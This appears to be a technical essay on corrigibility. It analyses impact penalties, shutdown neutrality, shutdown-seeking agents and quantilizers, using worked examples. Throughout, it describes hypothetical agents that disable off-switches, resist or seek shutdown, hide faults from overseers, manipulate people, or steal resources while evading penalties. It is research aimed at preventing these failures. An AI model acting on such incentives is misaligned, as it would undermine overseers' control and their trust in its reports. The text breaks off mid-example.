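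In Thornley's Work or Steal case, working earns $1 and stealing earns $2, with another $100 in a long run. Take the impacts of 0.25 and 1.5 from the example above, and suppose that the second step adds no penalty. The values are then:

| Option | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 − 0.25λ | 101 − 0.25λ |
| Steal | 2 − 1.5λ | 102 − 1.5λ |

Working is better at both lengths if 1.25λ is greater than 1, so the neutral agent works when λ exceeds 0.8. If the theft brings in $20 instead of $2, λ must exceed 19/1.25 = 15.2. This arithmetic is not in Thornley's paper or in *Conservative Agency*.

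An ordinary agent that can't cheaply disable the off-switch needs no penalty in either case, because the threat of shutdown already deters it from any theft under $99. To deter a neutral agent from the same thefts, λ would have to be about 78.

### Choosing the weight

Turner and colleagues suggest that λ can express how wrong the designer thinks the reward function might be. The right value of λ also depends on the units of the reward. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten, λ must be ten times higher to produce the same behaviour, so a value that works in one task is a poor guide to the right value for another.

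If the penalty's weight, λ, is too high, the agent becomes useless. In the gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer achieve any of its auxiliary goals. The scaled penalty for finishing was therefore exactly 1, which left an adjusted reward of 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finished. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and reducing it until the agent does something useful, which should lower the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough.

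Whether that procedure is safe depends on which useful-looking action comes first. Suppose the agent in Work or Steal can also do nothing at the first step, with no penalty and no effect on the later $100. The table gives the value of each option in a short run. In a long run every option is worth 100 more, so the ranking is the same.

| λ | Do nothing | Work | Steal $2 | Steal $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
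| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 18.5 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.25 | −5.5 | 12.5 |
| 14 | 0 | −2.5 | −19 | −1 |
| 16 | 0 | −3 | −22 | −4 |

With only the $2 theft available, the procedure succeeds. The agent does nothing until λ falls below 4, then works, and would start stealing only if λ fell below 0.8. With the $20 theft available, the agent does nothing until λ falls to about 13.3, and then it steals. The agent doesn't work at any value of λ. At λ = 16, it prefers working to stealing, but it prefers doing nothing to both.

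A suitable λ exists only if working earns more per unit of impact than any other option. Working earns $4 per unit, the $2 theft $1.33 and the $20 theft $13.33, so the theft must bring in less than $6. Turner has argued, for a later version of the penalty, that gradually lowering λ avoids catastrophe if every catastrophic plan has, say, ten times the penalty of the most far-reaching reasonable plan. In this example, theft has only six times the impact of working, and a theft that earns more than six times as much outweighs that difference.

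The penalty also doesn't measure whether an action is legal. If the $2 theft had an impact of 0.5, twice that of earning $1 honestly, both options would earn $4 per unit of impact. The agent would then steal at any λ below 4 and do nothing at any higher λ. To make it prefer honest money to stolen money, a developer would have to give it a separate dislike of theft, as Thornley suggests.

A fixed λ may also fail because the penalty has a maximum. If an auxiliary goal gives a reward of at most 1 per step and γ is 0.996, its attainable utility can't exceed 250. Suppose the agent's attainable utility would average 100 across these goals after doing nothing. However much the agent takes, the scaled gain can't exceed 150/100 = 1.5, while the reward from a theft has no such limit. Developers would need to limit the main reward too, or know roughly how large the biggest available theft is.

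### Larger environments and lost performance

The gridworlds have only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, introduced a much larger test and noted that attainable-utility penalties needed further research before anyone could apply them to such environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, then applied such a penalty to SafeLife.

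SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns reward by creating grey cells in marked areas or by removing red ones. The side-effect score measures how much the agent disturbs green cells, which don't affect its reward.

With billions of states, the agent couldn't learn how well it could pursue dozens of random goals, so the researchers used a single auxiliary goal. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, a neural network learned to compress its observations into one number, and that number became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent about a million steps learning to pursue this goal and another 3.9 million learning the main task with the penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. These λ values aren't comparable with those in the gridworlds, because this version leaves out SCALE.

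The table compares the penalized agent with one that the researchers trained by the same algorithm on the task reward alone.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells among still patterns | Higher | 28% of the unpenalized agent's |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | Lower | 63% |
| Create grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 111% of the unpenalized agent's | 39% |

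These results suggest that the penalty need not make an agent much worse at its task. Reward improved in two of the four tasks, and Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide learning. But they found that performance is sensitive to λ. In separate runs on the first task, the default setting kept 98% of the reward and roughly halved the side effects. A final λ of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values the agent stopped moving. The penalty increased computing time from 6 to 8 GPU-hours per trial.

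The penalty's small effect on performance may not generalize, for two reasons. The researchers tested the agents in the main comparison on the levels used for training, and in other runs side effects tended to increase as they added more levels. More importantly for resource gathering, the green cells don't help with the task, so the agent can often avoid them with little loss of performance. Extra money and compute usually do help, so a penalty that prevents an agent from acquiring them will probably reduce its performance more than in SafeLife, particularly if the task needs a large budget.

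### Gains that the agent could make later or give back

In SafeLife, the agent could move crates around with little penalty because it could put them back. A theorem in the same paper explains this. If the agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, then for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1, its attainable utilities in the two states differ by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ).

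This property is useful when the agent is moving crates but a problem when it is acquiring money. Suppose an agent can transfer a large sum into an account it controls within ten steps, and can return everything within ten steps. With γ at 0.996, the theorem limits the difference to about 9.8 for each auxiliary goal, out of a possible 250. The penalty for taking the money is therefore very small, although the agent could do a lot with the money before anyone asks for it back.

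The reason is the same one that makes the model-free agent fail on the off-switch task. If the agent can take the money now or later, doing nothing for one step only delays taking it slightly. Looking further ahead solves the problem for an off-switch, because the opportunity to disable it soon passes, but it doesn't help much if the agent can still take the money later. The impacts of 0.25 and 1.5 in Work or Steal make sense only because the agent can't steal after the first step.

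### Penalizing only gains in power

In 2020 Turner proposed a version of the penalty that deals with part of this problem. It replaces the auxiliary goals with the agent's own goal and penalizes only increases in how well the agent can achieve it. Let V(s) be the highest total of the main reward that the agent could get from state s, and let Q(s, ∅) be the highest total it could get if it first did nothing for a step. The penalty is λ multiplied by this fraction:

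max(E[V after a] − E[V after doing nothing], 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

Each part addresses a weakness of the earlier penalty:

- An agent that measures its power by some other goal may find a way to become much better at its own goal without the measure changing. Using the agent's own goal is meant to remove this loophole.
- The numerator leaves out the reward from the current step, so the agent pays for becoming more able to earn reward later and pays nothing for earning it now.
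- The denominator is what the agent loses by doing nothing for a step. When waiting costs very little, both parts of the fraction are small, so the penalty doesn't vanish.
- A loss of ability costs nothing, so the agent can choose a modest plan that leaves it with fewer options.

On the off-switch task, Turner reported that this agent disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or lower, compared with 1 or lower for the original model-free agent. It also incurred no penalty for reaching the goal.

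In Work or Steal, this version does not prevent the theft. The stolen $2 is immediate reward, and stealing doesn't increase what the agent could earn at the second step, so the numerator is zero at every λ. Turner acknowledges the general point, which he credits to Evan Hubinger, that this version is safe only if it is safe for the agent to maximize its reward one step at a time.

The penalty works better when the agent can invest what it steals. Suppose the stolen money would let the agent earn an extra $10 at the second step. Leaving shutdown out of the calculation, the numerator is 10 and the denominator is 112 − 100 = 12, so the penalty for stealing is about 0.83λ. Honest work still carries no penalty because it doesn't increase later earnings. Once λ exceeds 13.2, working is better than stealing at both run lengths, and raising λ further doesn't make the agent stop working. These figures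 come from applying Turner's formula to a modified version of Thornley's case.

Other researchers criticized the proposal on several grounds. One argued that a penalty on the agent's own goal makes the reward work directly against itself, so depending on λ the agent may do nothing or ignore the penalty. The same critic described an AI that designs viruses in a laboratory. The penalty would discourage it from reading biology textbooks, because they would make it better at its job, but not from letting a virus escape, because that wouldn't make it any better at its job.

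Another critic doubted that "achieve the goal without becoming more able to achieve it" is a clear instruction. Turner compared it to telling a factory manager to make paperclips without expanding production capacity. The critic asked whether the manager could still repair broken machines, make people work longer hours or find better steel. Turner accepted that his equations didn't work as well as he would like but still thought the underlying idea was promising. The critics' strongest practical point is that the off-switch gridworld was then the only test of this version.

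### Language-model agents

Applying either penalty to an agent built on a language model would be harder. Such an agent might work with email, a web browser and a company's bank account. The developer would need good estimates of how well the agent could pursue other goals through these, and would have to define clearly what doing nothing means when customers and other software keep acting. Estimating one auxiliary goal in SafeLife, a far simpler world, took about a million training steps.

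The idea still appears in current research. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), on supervising AI systems, sets out the original penalty with a designated baseline action in place of doing nothing. It notes that penalizing absolute change, instead of only losses, helps avoid giving an agent a reason to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) proposes shifting research attention from one agent's options to a supervisor's ability to intervene across many agents. This could matter for gathering that no single agent's penalty would detect, such as when many agents each take a small amount.

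A simpler approach is to penalize a particular harm. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do each other favours outside the intended workflow, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. In situations set up as traps, a penalty on favours that hurt the absent team reduced the harm rate from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents who asked for help fell by the same amount. That loss is fairly small for such a large reduction in harm, but the developers had to know in advance which harm to penalize. The equivalent for resource gathering would be a penalty on named resources, such as cloud spending or new login credentials. It would be much easier to compute than attainable utility, but it would miss any resource that nobody had listed.

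Developers can also restrict an agent's tools directly. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes Progent, which gives each tool call only the access it needs, and POLAR, which blocks calls whose effects are hard to reverse. These controls don't require anyone to choose a λ, and the agent can't bypass them for a larger reward. But a rule against irreversible actions has much the same weakness as the attainable-utility penalty, since an agent that could return money within a few steps may still be free to take it.

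## When does a penalty itself give the agent a reason to seek or avoid shutdown?

An impact penalty can give an agent a reason to seek shutdown, avoid it, or hide facts that would lead people to order it. Neutrality removes only some of these reasons. A neutral agent compares its options separately for each run length. A penalty that depends only on run length is the same for every option in such a comparison, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice. But a penalty on a particular act lowers that act's value at every run length, which gives the agent a reason to avoid the act, even if the act is allowing shutdown.

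### Penalties that add up over time

Suppose a robot has rescued a vase, and its baseline is a world in which it never acted and the vase broke. The robot therefore loses 0.5 for every step in which the vase stays whole. It can no longer reach the vase and has no more reward to earn. The run lasts two steps unless the robot is shut down after the first. The chance of shutdown is 0.1 if the robot behaves normally, but it can raise this to 0.9 by behaving badly, which reduces its reward by 0.1. These figures are invented.

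| Option | Total if the run lasts one step | Total if it lasts two steps | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behave normally | −0.5 (probability 0.1) | −1.0 (probability 0.9) | −0.95 |
| Seek shutdown | −0.6 (probability 0.9) | −1.1 (probability 0.1) | −0.65 |

A robot that maximizes its expected total seeks shutdown, and would accept a loss of up to 0.4 to do so. A neutral robot behaves normally, because seeking shutdown leaves it 0.1 worse off at each length. A robot following Neutrality+ also behaves normally, because the sum is −1.5 for behaving normally and −1.7 for seeking shutdown.

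Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that an idealized agent, which knows its environment perfectly and maximizes its total reward, treats death exactly like a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. They define death as the point after which the agent observes nothing and does nothing. If all rewards are zero or more, the agent avoids any action that brings certain and immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it has one. Subtracting 1 from every reward can therefore turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one, although subtracting a constant normally doesn't change an agent's behavior. A penalty isn't a constant, but it has the same effect if it pushes the highest total reward the agent can still expect below zero.

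Some researchers see a use for this behaviour. Martin and colleagues suggest that a suicidal agent could act as its own tripwire by destroying itself once it became capable enough to be dangerous, though they concede that such an agent would also be a safety risk. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. Developers might keep the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, so an agent that learned to hack would use the skill to switch itself off.

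The standard objection, from Soares and colleagues, is that an agent like this will manipulate people into switching it off. In one of Goldstein and Robinson's examples, an agent that should produce cute pictures of animals produces disturbing ones instead so that people will shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this is a safe way to fail, and that developers could respond with a slow shutdown, which leaves the agent with too little compute to keep manipulating anyone. Doing the task would then be a better way to get shut down. This reply is reasonable if developers have built the agent's whole environment around the goal of shutdown. It doesn't help much if an agent with access to email and a bank account starts to seek shutdown by accident because its penalties have added up.

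A penalty meant to limit resource gathering could in principle motivate it on the largest possible scale, if the penalty makes the agent want to be shut down. Arbital's *Shutdown utility function* describes an agent that wants to be off and builds a second agent to take over all the matter in the universe, so that nobody can ever switch the first one back on. Goldstein and Robinson think this is unlikely, because an agent that has shut down can do nothing more to secure its goal, and one that tries to disempower people before shutting down risks being stopped. They also expect the agent to want anything it builds to be safe. Their view seems plausible for an agent in a hurry, but less so for one that can build a helper with little effort.

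Neutrality removes the motive in all these cases, provided that the agent must give up something it values to seek shutdown. The choice of baseline can also remove the motive. Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing from that point on, so doing nothing never incurs a penalty. If doing nothing also never earns negative reward, the agent can always expect a total of at least zero, and shutdown is no improvement. The problem remains for baselines that keep penalizing old changes, and for agents whose running costs reduce their reward.

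An uncertain penalty is an exception. Thornley shows that a neutral agent may bind itself in advance to seek shutdown after bad news, and learning that it faces a penalty is bad news. Suppose the robot has a 50% chance of facing a penalty of 4 at the second step and will soon learn whether it does. The chance of shutdown before that step is 0.1 either way, so the average penalty in two-step runs is 2. By giving up 0.1 in the same units, the robot can set a device that raises the chance of shutdown to 0.9 if the news is bad. Most two-step runs will then follow good news, so their average penalty falls to 0.4.

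In this invented case, the device leaves the robot 0.1 worse off in a short run and 1.5 better off in a long one. Neutrality doesn't settle whether the robot should use the device, and Neutrality+ favours using it. If the robot can't commit in advance, it will keep running after learning that its penalty is high, because seeking shutdown then is worse in both short and long runs. An agent that shuts itself down whenever its penalty turns out to be high is more useless than dangerous, but developers would still want to know why it kept stopping.

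### A baseline in which the agent stays on

In Thornley's Allow/Resist case, an agent that resists shutdown makes one fewer paperclip at each run length, so a neutral agent allows shutdown. An impact penalty can reverse this choice if allowing shutdown has the larger impact. Suppose the agent can achieve 10 on an auxiliary goal if it stays on and 0 if it doesn't, and the developers measure impact against a baseline in which the agent is certain to stay on. If it allows shutdown, it has a 0.1 chance of staying on, so its attainable utility falls from 10 to 1, a scaled impact of 0.9. If it resists, it has a 0.9 chance of staying on, so its attainable utility falls only to 9, a scaled impact of 0.1.

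The penalty's weight, λ, multiplies both figures, so when λ is 2.5, the penalty for allowing shutdown is 2 higher than the penalty for resisting. The agent incurs the penalty at the first step, when it makes its choice, whether or not shutdown follows. The table shows the effect of applying a penalty of 2 in different places. The paperclip totals are Thornley's, and the penalties are invented.

| Where the charge of 2 falls | Allow: short run, long run | Resist: short run, long run | Neutral agent |
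|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1, 3 | 0, 2 | Allows |
| On allowing shutdown | −1, 1 | 0, 2 | Resists |
| On any run that ends after one step | −1, 3 | −2, 2 | Allows |
| On resisting shutdown | 1, 3 | −2, 0 | Allows |

If the agent is charged more than 1 for allowing shutdown, Neutrality requires it to resist, because resisting is then better at both lengths. A designer could easily make this mistake, because "the agent should stay as capable as it is now" looks like a cautious standard. An agent that is on will satisfy that standard best by staying on.

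The third row shows that a penalty for shutdown itself, however large, gives a neutral agent no reason to seek or avoid shutdown. An agent that resists and fails receives the same penalty as one that never resisted, so the penalty doesn't affect how the agent compares its options for a short run. A developer can therefore use such a penalty to record the harm of an early shutdown, but must not penalize the agent for actions that make an early shutdown more likely.

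The last row shows what the do-nothing baseline should produce if it includes the coming shutdown. Doing nothing and allowing shutdown both leave the agent with an attainable utility of 1, so allowing shutdown has no impact. Resisting raises attainable utility to 9. The full method in *Conservative Agency* relies on this comparison when it leaves the off-switch alone. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, which presents an early version of the attainable-utility penalty, proves that if an agent already prefers doing nothing to either disabling its off-switch or switching itself off, adding the penalty never changes that preference. This is because doing nothing has a penalty of zero, and the penalty for the other two actions can't be negative.

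A penalty on resisting can also settle cases that neutrality leaves open, such as Thornley's variant where successful resistance is evidence of power. A penalty of k at the first step lowers the totals for resisting from 0 and 10 to −k and 10 − k, while the totals for allowing shutdown stay at 1 and 3. Neutrality+ then favours allowing shutdown once k exceeds 3, and Neutrality does so once k reaches 7. These thresholds are not in Thornley's paper. Thornley points out that, more generally, even a weak and patchy aversion to resisting shutdown would help, since resisting would then have a downside in more situations. A penalty with the right baseline is one way to create that aversion.

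A penalty measured against doing nothing discourages shutdown when shutting down needs the agent's help. Arbital suggests that an "abort" function would be better than plain shutdown, because it would safely stop all the AI's plans and save the AI to disk with its logs intact. If the agent has to carry out these steps, doing nothing means staying on, so the penalty applies when it complies. The penalty in *Towards a New Impact Measure* does apply to an agent that switches itself off when it would otherwise have stayed on.

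Neutrality may not help here. If shutdown means receiving a signal, as Thornley suggests, the run has the same length whether the agent complies with the signal or ignores it. The agent can therefore prefer one to the other, and the penalty gives it a reason to prefer ignoring the signal. It would be safer to use a switch that works without the agent's cooperation, or a penalty that exempts whatever the agent does to comply.

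### Reporting a fault

The attainable-utility penalty counts losses of ability as well as gains, so it discourages the agent from doing anything that makes shutdown more likely, including honestly reporting that something has gone wrong.

Suppose the agent has found a fault in its own code. If it does nothing, it has a 0.9 chance of staying on, and its attainable utility is 9. If it reports the fault, the chance falls to 0.1 and its attainable utility to 1. The scaled impact of reporting is 8/9, or about 0.89. The developers have also trained the agent to value honesty, so a report is worth 0.5 to it.

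| | Value of reporting, short run | Value of reporting, long run |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Penalty with λ = 1 | −0.39 | −0.39 |

A neutral agent reports the fault when there is no penalty, because it doesn't mind that the report will probably end its run early. With the penalty, it keeps quiet once λ exceeds about 0.56. An ordinary agent would already have had a reason to keep quiet, because it earns nothing after shutdown. Neutrality removes that reason, but the penalty adds a similar one that neutrality can't remove, because the agent is penalized for the report at every run length. This case is invented, but the result holds for any penalty on losses that takes account of how the agent's actions affect its chance of shutdown.

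The same penalty also discourages concealment. If people are about to discover the fault, the agent would probably be shut down if it did nothing, so hiding the evidence would greatly increase its abilities. *Towards a New Impact Measure* describes the overall effect as respect for the expected status quo. This is desirable when people already know what they need to know, but otherwise a good agent should disturb the expected status quo, because it is one in which a faulty agent keeps running.

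A developer could penalize only gains in attainable utility. The agent would then not be penalized for reports, and it would still be penalized for disabling the switch and for most resource gathering. But it would also be penalized for some good behaviour. If careful work makes its overseers trust it more and raises its chance of staying on from 0.5 to 0.9, its attainable utility rises from 5 to 9, an impact of 0.8. Thornley points out that avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resistance, while avoiding it by satisfying the user does not, and that the difference depends on what people want. A penalty on attainable utility treats the two alike. Penalizing only gains would also remove the protection against side effects such as pushing a crate into a corner.

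Designers could also reward the agent for each report. The scaled impact of a pure loss can't exceed 1, because the agent can't lose more ability than it would have had by doing nothing. A reward larger than λ for each report would therefore always outweigh the penalty, but it might also give the agent a reason to cause faults in order to report them.

It may be better to change the baseline from "do nothing" to "report any known fault, then do nothing". In the example above, silence would then have an impact of 8 and reporting would have none. This works only for faults the agent recognizes, and somebody would have to define what counts as a fault.

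### Real risks or fixed risks

All these calculations use the real chance of shutdown after each action. There is an alternative, which neither Thornley nor Turner and colleagues discuss. An agent with Neutrality+ acts as if it couldn't affect the chance of shutdown, and a developer could calculate the auxiliary values in the same way:

fixed-risk Q_i(s, a) = the sum over l of w_l · Q_i,l(s, a)

Here Q_i,l(s, a) is the highest total the agent could get on auxiliary goal i after action a if the run lasts l steps. The weights w_l are probabilities that the developer chooses once and applies to every action.

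The next table compares the two methods using invented figures. By default, the agent has a 0.5 chance of staying on, and if it does, it can achieve 10 on the auxiliary goal. Stealing someone else's login details would raise the 10 to 20.

| Action | Real chance of staying on | Impact with real risks | Impact with fixed risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the off-switch | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Report a fault | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
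| Steal the login details secretly | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Steal the login details openly | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

With fixed risks, disabling the switch registers no impact, so the penalty no longer gives the agent any reason to leave the switch alone, and only neutrality can keep the agent from disabling it. The advantage is that the agent incurs no penalty for reporting a fault.

The last row matters most for resource gathering. With real risks, an open theft has no measured impact. It doubles what the agent could do if it stays on but halves the chance that it will stay on, so the agent's attainable utility is 5 before and after. The higher chance of shutdown would give an ordinary agent some reason not to steal, but it doesn't deter a neutral agent, which gets the login details without a penalty. With several auxiliary goals, the two effects would cancel less exactly, since the details would help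 with some goals more than others, but the penalty would still be too low. Thornley's Work or Steal case has the same structure, because the theft there makes early shutdown 99% likely.

A penalty with real risks can therefore give a neutral agent a reason to seek shutdown. Suppose the agent can either steal secretly and incur a penalty of λ, or give up 0.1 to make the same theft conspicuous and avoid the penalty. If λ is greater than 0.1, the conspicuous theft is better at every run length, so Neutrality requires it. The agent then gives up 0.1 to make its own shutdown more likely, which neutrality should prevent.

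This trick works only if a single action brings both the gain and the extra risk. If the agent steals first and draws attention to itself afterwards, a stepwise baseline penalizes it for both. *Towards a New Impact Measure* shows that dividing a plan into finer steps never lowers the total penalty, so developers could prevent some uses of the trick by measuring impact more often. That wouldn't help when the gain and the risk can't be separated, as with a bank robbery and the attention it attracts.

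A related loophole affects penalties that measure ability only at the end of a plan. Suppose that people will shut the agent down in a hundred steps. The agent could seize control now and set itself to switch off at that same moment. It would then be off after a hundred steps whether or not it had seized control, so the penalty would register no difference in ability. The early version of the penalty closes this loophole by also measuring ability immediately after each action and using the larger figure. An ordinary agent that schedules its own shutdown also gives up everything it could have earned later. A neutral agent doesn't count that as a loss, so it has less reason to avoid the loophole.

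Even an agent that is supposed to use real risks may come to underestimate them. AIXI is an idealized agent that has to learn about its environment. Martin and colleagues prove that as AIXI survives, its estimate of the chance of death on the path it follows tends to zero, even if the true chance doesn't. This happens because it observes only the times when it survived. If a deployed agent learned about shutdown in this way, it would gradually come to treat disabling the switch as a change that makes no difference.

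That result is about an agent that has one continuous life and that nobody could build. Ordinary training includes many runs that end in shutdown, and an agent can learn from them. But the risk of shutdown may be different in deployment, and a long-running agent would have little evidence about the difference.

Using fixed risks to set the penalty doesn't require the agent to believe anything false. Thornley criticizes proposals to convince agents that shutdown is impossible, partly because the false belief might lead to other false beliefs, or the agents might discover the truth and abandon it. A neutral agent can know exactly how its actions affect the chance of shutdown, while a separate calculation sets the penalty without using that knowledge.

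### When doing nothing leads to shutdown

SCALE, the penalty's divisor, is small if doing nothing will probably lead to shutdown. Suppose again that the agent can achieve 10 if it stays on, and that disabling the switch gives it a 0.9 chance of staying on.

| Chance of staying on by default | SCALE | Scaled impact of disabling the switch | Scaled impact of stealing the login details secretly |
|---|---|---|---|
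| 0.5 | 5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 89 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Undefined | Undefined |

This helps up to a point. The penalty for disabling the switch grows as shutdown becomes more likely, which is when an ordinary agent would have the strongest incentive to disable it. The penalty for theft stays the same, because a lower chance of staying on reduces the gain and SCALE by the same proportion.

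When shutdown is certain, the formula divides by zero. Turner and colleagues rule this out by requiring SCALE to be positive. *Towards a New Impact Measure* measures impact in units of a tiny reference action, such as making one paperclip, and has the same problem when that action makes no difference to the agent's abilities. It therefore gives every action except doing nothing a prohibitive penalty, and lets developers take the agent offline as soon as it signals that it has reached this point. This prevents any last-minute resistance, but an agent with a scheduled shutdown might stop before saving its work or warning anyone that a job was half finished.

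Setting a minimum for SCALE avoids the freeze but creates a worse problem. If SCALE can't fall below 1, the agent can keep working until the end, and disabling the switch still has an impact of about 9. But secretly stealing the login details has an impact of only 0.1 when the chance of staying on is 0.01, and none when shutdown is certain, because an agent that is about to be off has no use for extra abilities. If the theft also puts money in the user's account before the run ends, a neutral agent will go ahead with it. The penalty would therefore stop limiting resource gathering just before every scheduled shutdown.

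Fixed risks also avoid this. With the weights from the earlier example, SCALE stays at 5 whatever the real chance of shutdown, and stealing the login details always has an impact of 1.

### When the penalty and neutrality support each other

Neutrality reliably prevents an agent from resisting shutdown only when the agent would lose something by resisting. A penalty preserves that condition as long as the extra penalty for allowing shutdown is no greater than that loss at every trajectory length and smaller at one or more. Thornley's paperclip agent loses one paperclip by resisting, so the margin is 1. A software agent might be able to resist with a single command, which would leave almost no margin. The safe rule is never to penalize allowing shutdown more than resisting it. For the same reason, an action's penalty shouldn't fall because the action makes shutdown more likely.

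Fixed risks satisfy both rules automatically, because the penalty then doesn't depend on how an action affects the chance of shutdown. They are suitable when the penalty only has to limit resource gathering and neutrality is responsible for the agent's behaviour around shutdown. But if training makes the agent only roughly neutral, the penalty no longer provides a backup.

Using fixed shutdown risks in the penalty also stops it from discouraging accidental resistance, as in Thornley's case of the paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button. Suppose the next-best site would yield 0.2 fewer paperclips, and building on the button raises the agent's chance of staying on from 0.5 to 0.9. If the penalty uses the real risks, building on the button has an extra impact of 0.8, so the agent chooses the other site when λ exceeds 0.25. If the penalty uses fixed risks, the agent builds on the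 button.

A developer could recover this protection by adding a separate penalty for anything that makes the off-switch less likely to work when somebody uses it, such as disabling the switch or building a factory on top of it. This differs from a penalty for making shutdown less likely, because reporting a fault, earning the overseers' trust and stealing openly all change the chance that somebody will use the switch, but not whether it works.

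Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* goes further. It gives access to the switch its own term and ranks that term, along with deference to people and truthfulness, strictly above an attainable-utility penalty and the task reward. Under such a ranking, no value of λ could make an agent score higher by staying silent about a fault than by reporting it honestly. But penalizing damage to the switch doesn't stop an agent from talking people out of pressing it, and neutrality rules that out only when the agent would have to give up something it values to persuade them.

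## Does neutrality survive when the agent is made to choose conservatively?

An impact penalty lowers the value of some plans, but the agent still takes whichever plan has the highest value. Conservative rules change how the agent chooses. It might sample from a set of good plans, assume the worst about each plan, or stay close to what a trusted person would do. Neutrality stops an agent from resisting shutdown only if the agent also satisfies Maximality, meaning it never takes a plan it ranks below an available alternative. Some conservative rules make the agent deliberately take a lower-ranked plan.

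### How a quantilizer works

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her results. A formal definition appears in a paper by Carey (2019), *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* The procedure has four steps:

1. Developers supply a base distribution D, which gives each action a probability, such as the chance that a person would take it.
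2. The agent ranks the actions by utility.
3. Starting from the top, it keeps actions until their combined probability under D reaches q.
4. It samples one of the actions it has kept, in proportion to D.

Each action a that the quantilizer keeps has probability D(a)/q, except that the last one kept may have less so that the total is 1. All other actions have probability zero. The probability Q(a) that the quantilizer takes action a is therefore never more than D(a)/q.

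Taylor's bound follows in one line. Let C(a) be the harm that action a does, which is zero or more and which nobody needs to know:

E_Q[C] = the sum over a of Q(a) · C(a) ≤ the sum over a of (D(a)/q) · C(a) = E_D[C]/q

A quantilizer with a q of 0.1 therefore does at most ten times the expected harm of the base distribution, however badly the developers wrote its utility function.

As a made-up example, suppose people doing some task acquire $50 more than they need, on average. A 0.1-quantilizer then acquires at most $500 too much on average, so the chance that it exceeds its needs by $50,000 or more is at most 1%. These limits don't apply to a maximizer.

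The limit is much weaker for common behaviour. If 1% of people would steal in Thornley's Work or Steal case, and the agent ranks theft first, a 0.01-quantilizer always steals.

MIRI adds that quantilizers have an advantage over agents that accept any result above some threshold. Such an agent might build a maximizer to do its work, because that's an effective way to pass the threshold. A quantilizer is unlikely to do so if building a maximizer has a very low probability under the base distribution.

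Taylor also proved that if you know only that the base policy has a limited expected loss, you can't do better than quantilize, as a comment in *Explained simply quantilizers* puts it. Carey shows that which method has the best guarantee depends on what the utility function leaves out. If it omits harms that could be of any size, quantilizing has the best guarantee. If it omits benefits of any size but only limited harms, either copying people or maximizing has a better one. If both could be of any size, only copying has a guarantee. Resource gathering mostly fits the first case, since the worry is that the developers left out large harms.

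Carey tested the idea on three games with misleading rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and a maximizer learned to lean until it fell over. Quantilizers that learned from human play did better than the maximizers in all three games by the true measure of success. But only the hopping robot with a q of 0.01 did much better than simply copying the human play. In the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than copying, even in video pinball, the one game that met the conditions for the guarantee. Real quantilizers only approximate D from a limited sample. In the hopping game, the best 1% of the 3,835 recordings is about 38. A reply in a newsletter discussion at Forethought, a research organisation, says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

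A simpler method, also mentioned in the comment on quantilizers, is to draw N actions from the base distribution D and take the best. The agent can only take an action it has drawn, so the chance that it takes a given action a is at most N · D(a), the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N.

### Why the limit weakens over repeated choices

The bound applies to a single choice. If an agent quantilizes separately at each of n steps, it can multiply the probability of an n-step plan by up to (1/q)^n. With five independent choices and q = 0.1, this factor is 100,000.

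An agent can reach this limit. Suppose a scheme for taking over a supplier's account needs five unusual steps, each of which a person would take one time in ten. A person would complete the scheme about once in 100,000 attempts. A 0.1-quantilizer that ranks the right action first at every step would complete it every time.

Developers could raise q to compensate, but the agent soon does little more than copy people.

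| Number of choices | Largest factor at q = 0.1 | q that keeps the factor at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 10^20 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.998 |

According to MIRI, Taylor recognized that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One remedy is to quantilize once, over policies that specify what to do in every situation, so that the factor stays at 1/q. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a method of this kind for worlds with finitely many states and shows that an agent can compute it in polynomial time. The method generalizes a treatment of repeated games that assumes the costs are independent. This assumption fits resource gathering badly, because fifty purchases may be harmful together even if each is harmless alone.

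Choosing a whole policy in advance is also a problem for neutrality. Thornley concedes that neutral agents that can bind themselves beforehand may arrange to resist shutdown after good news. In one of his cases, an agent has an even chance of good or bad news. After bad news, its run is certain to be long and earns $2 in total. After good news, a short run earns $2 and a long run earns $5. The chance of a long run is then 0.2, or 0.8 if the agent resists shutdown.

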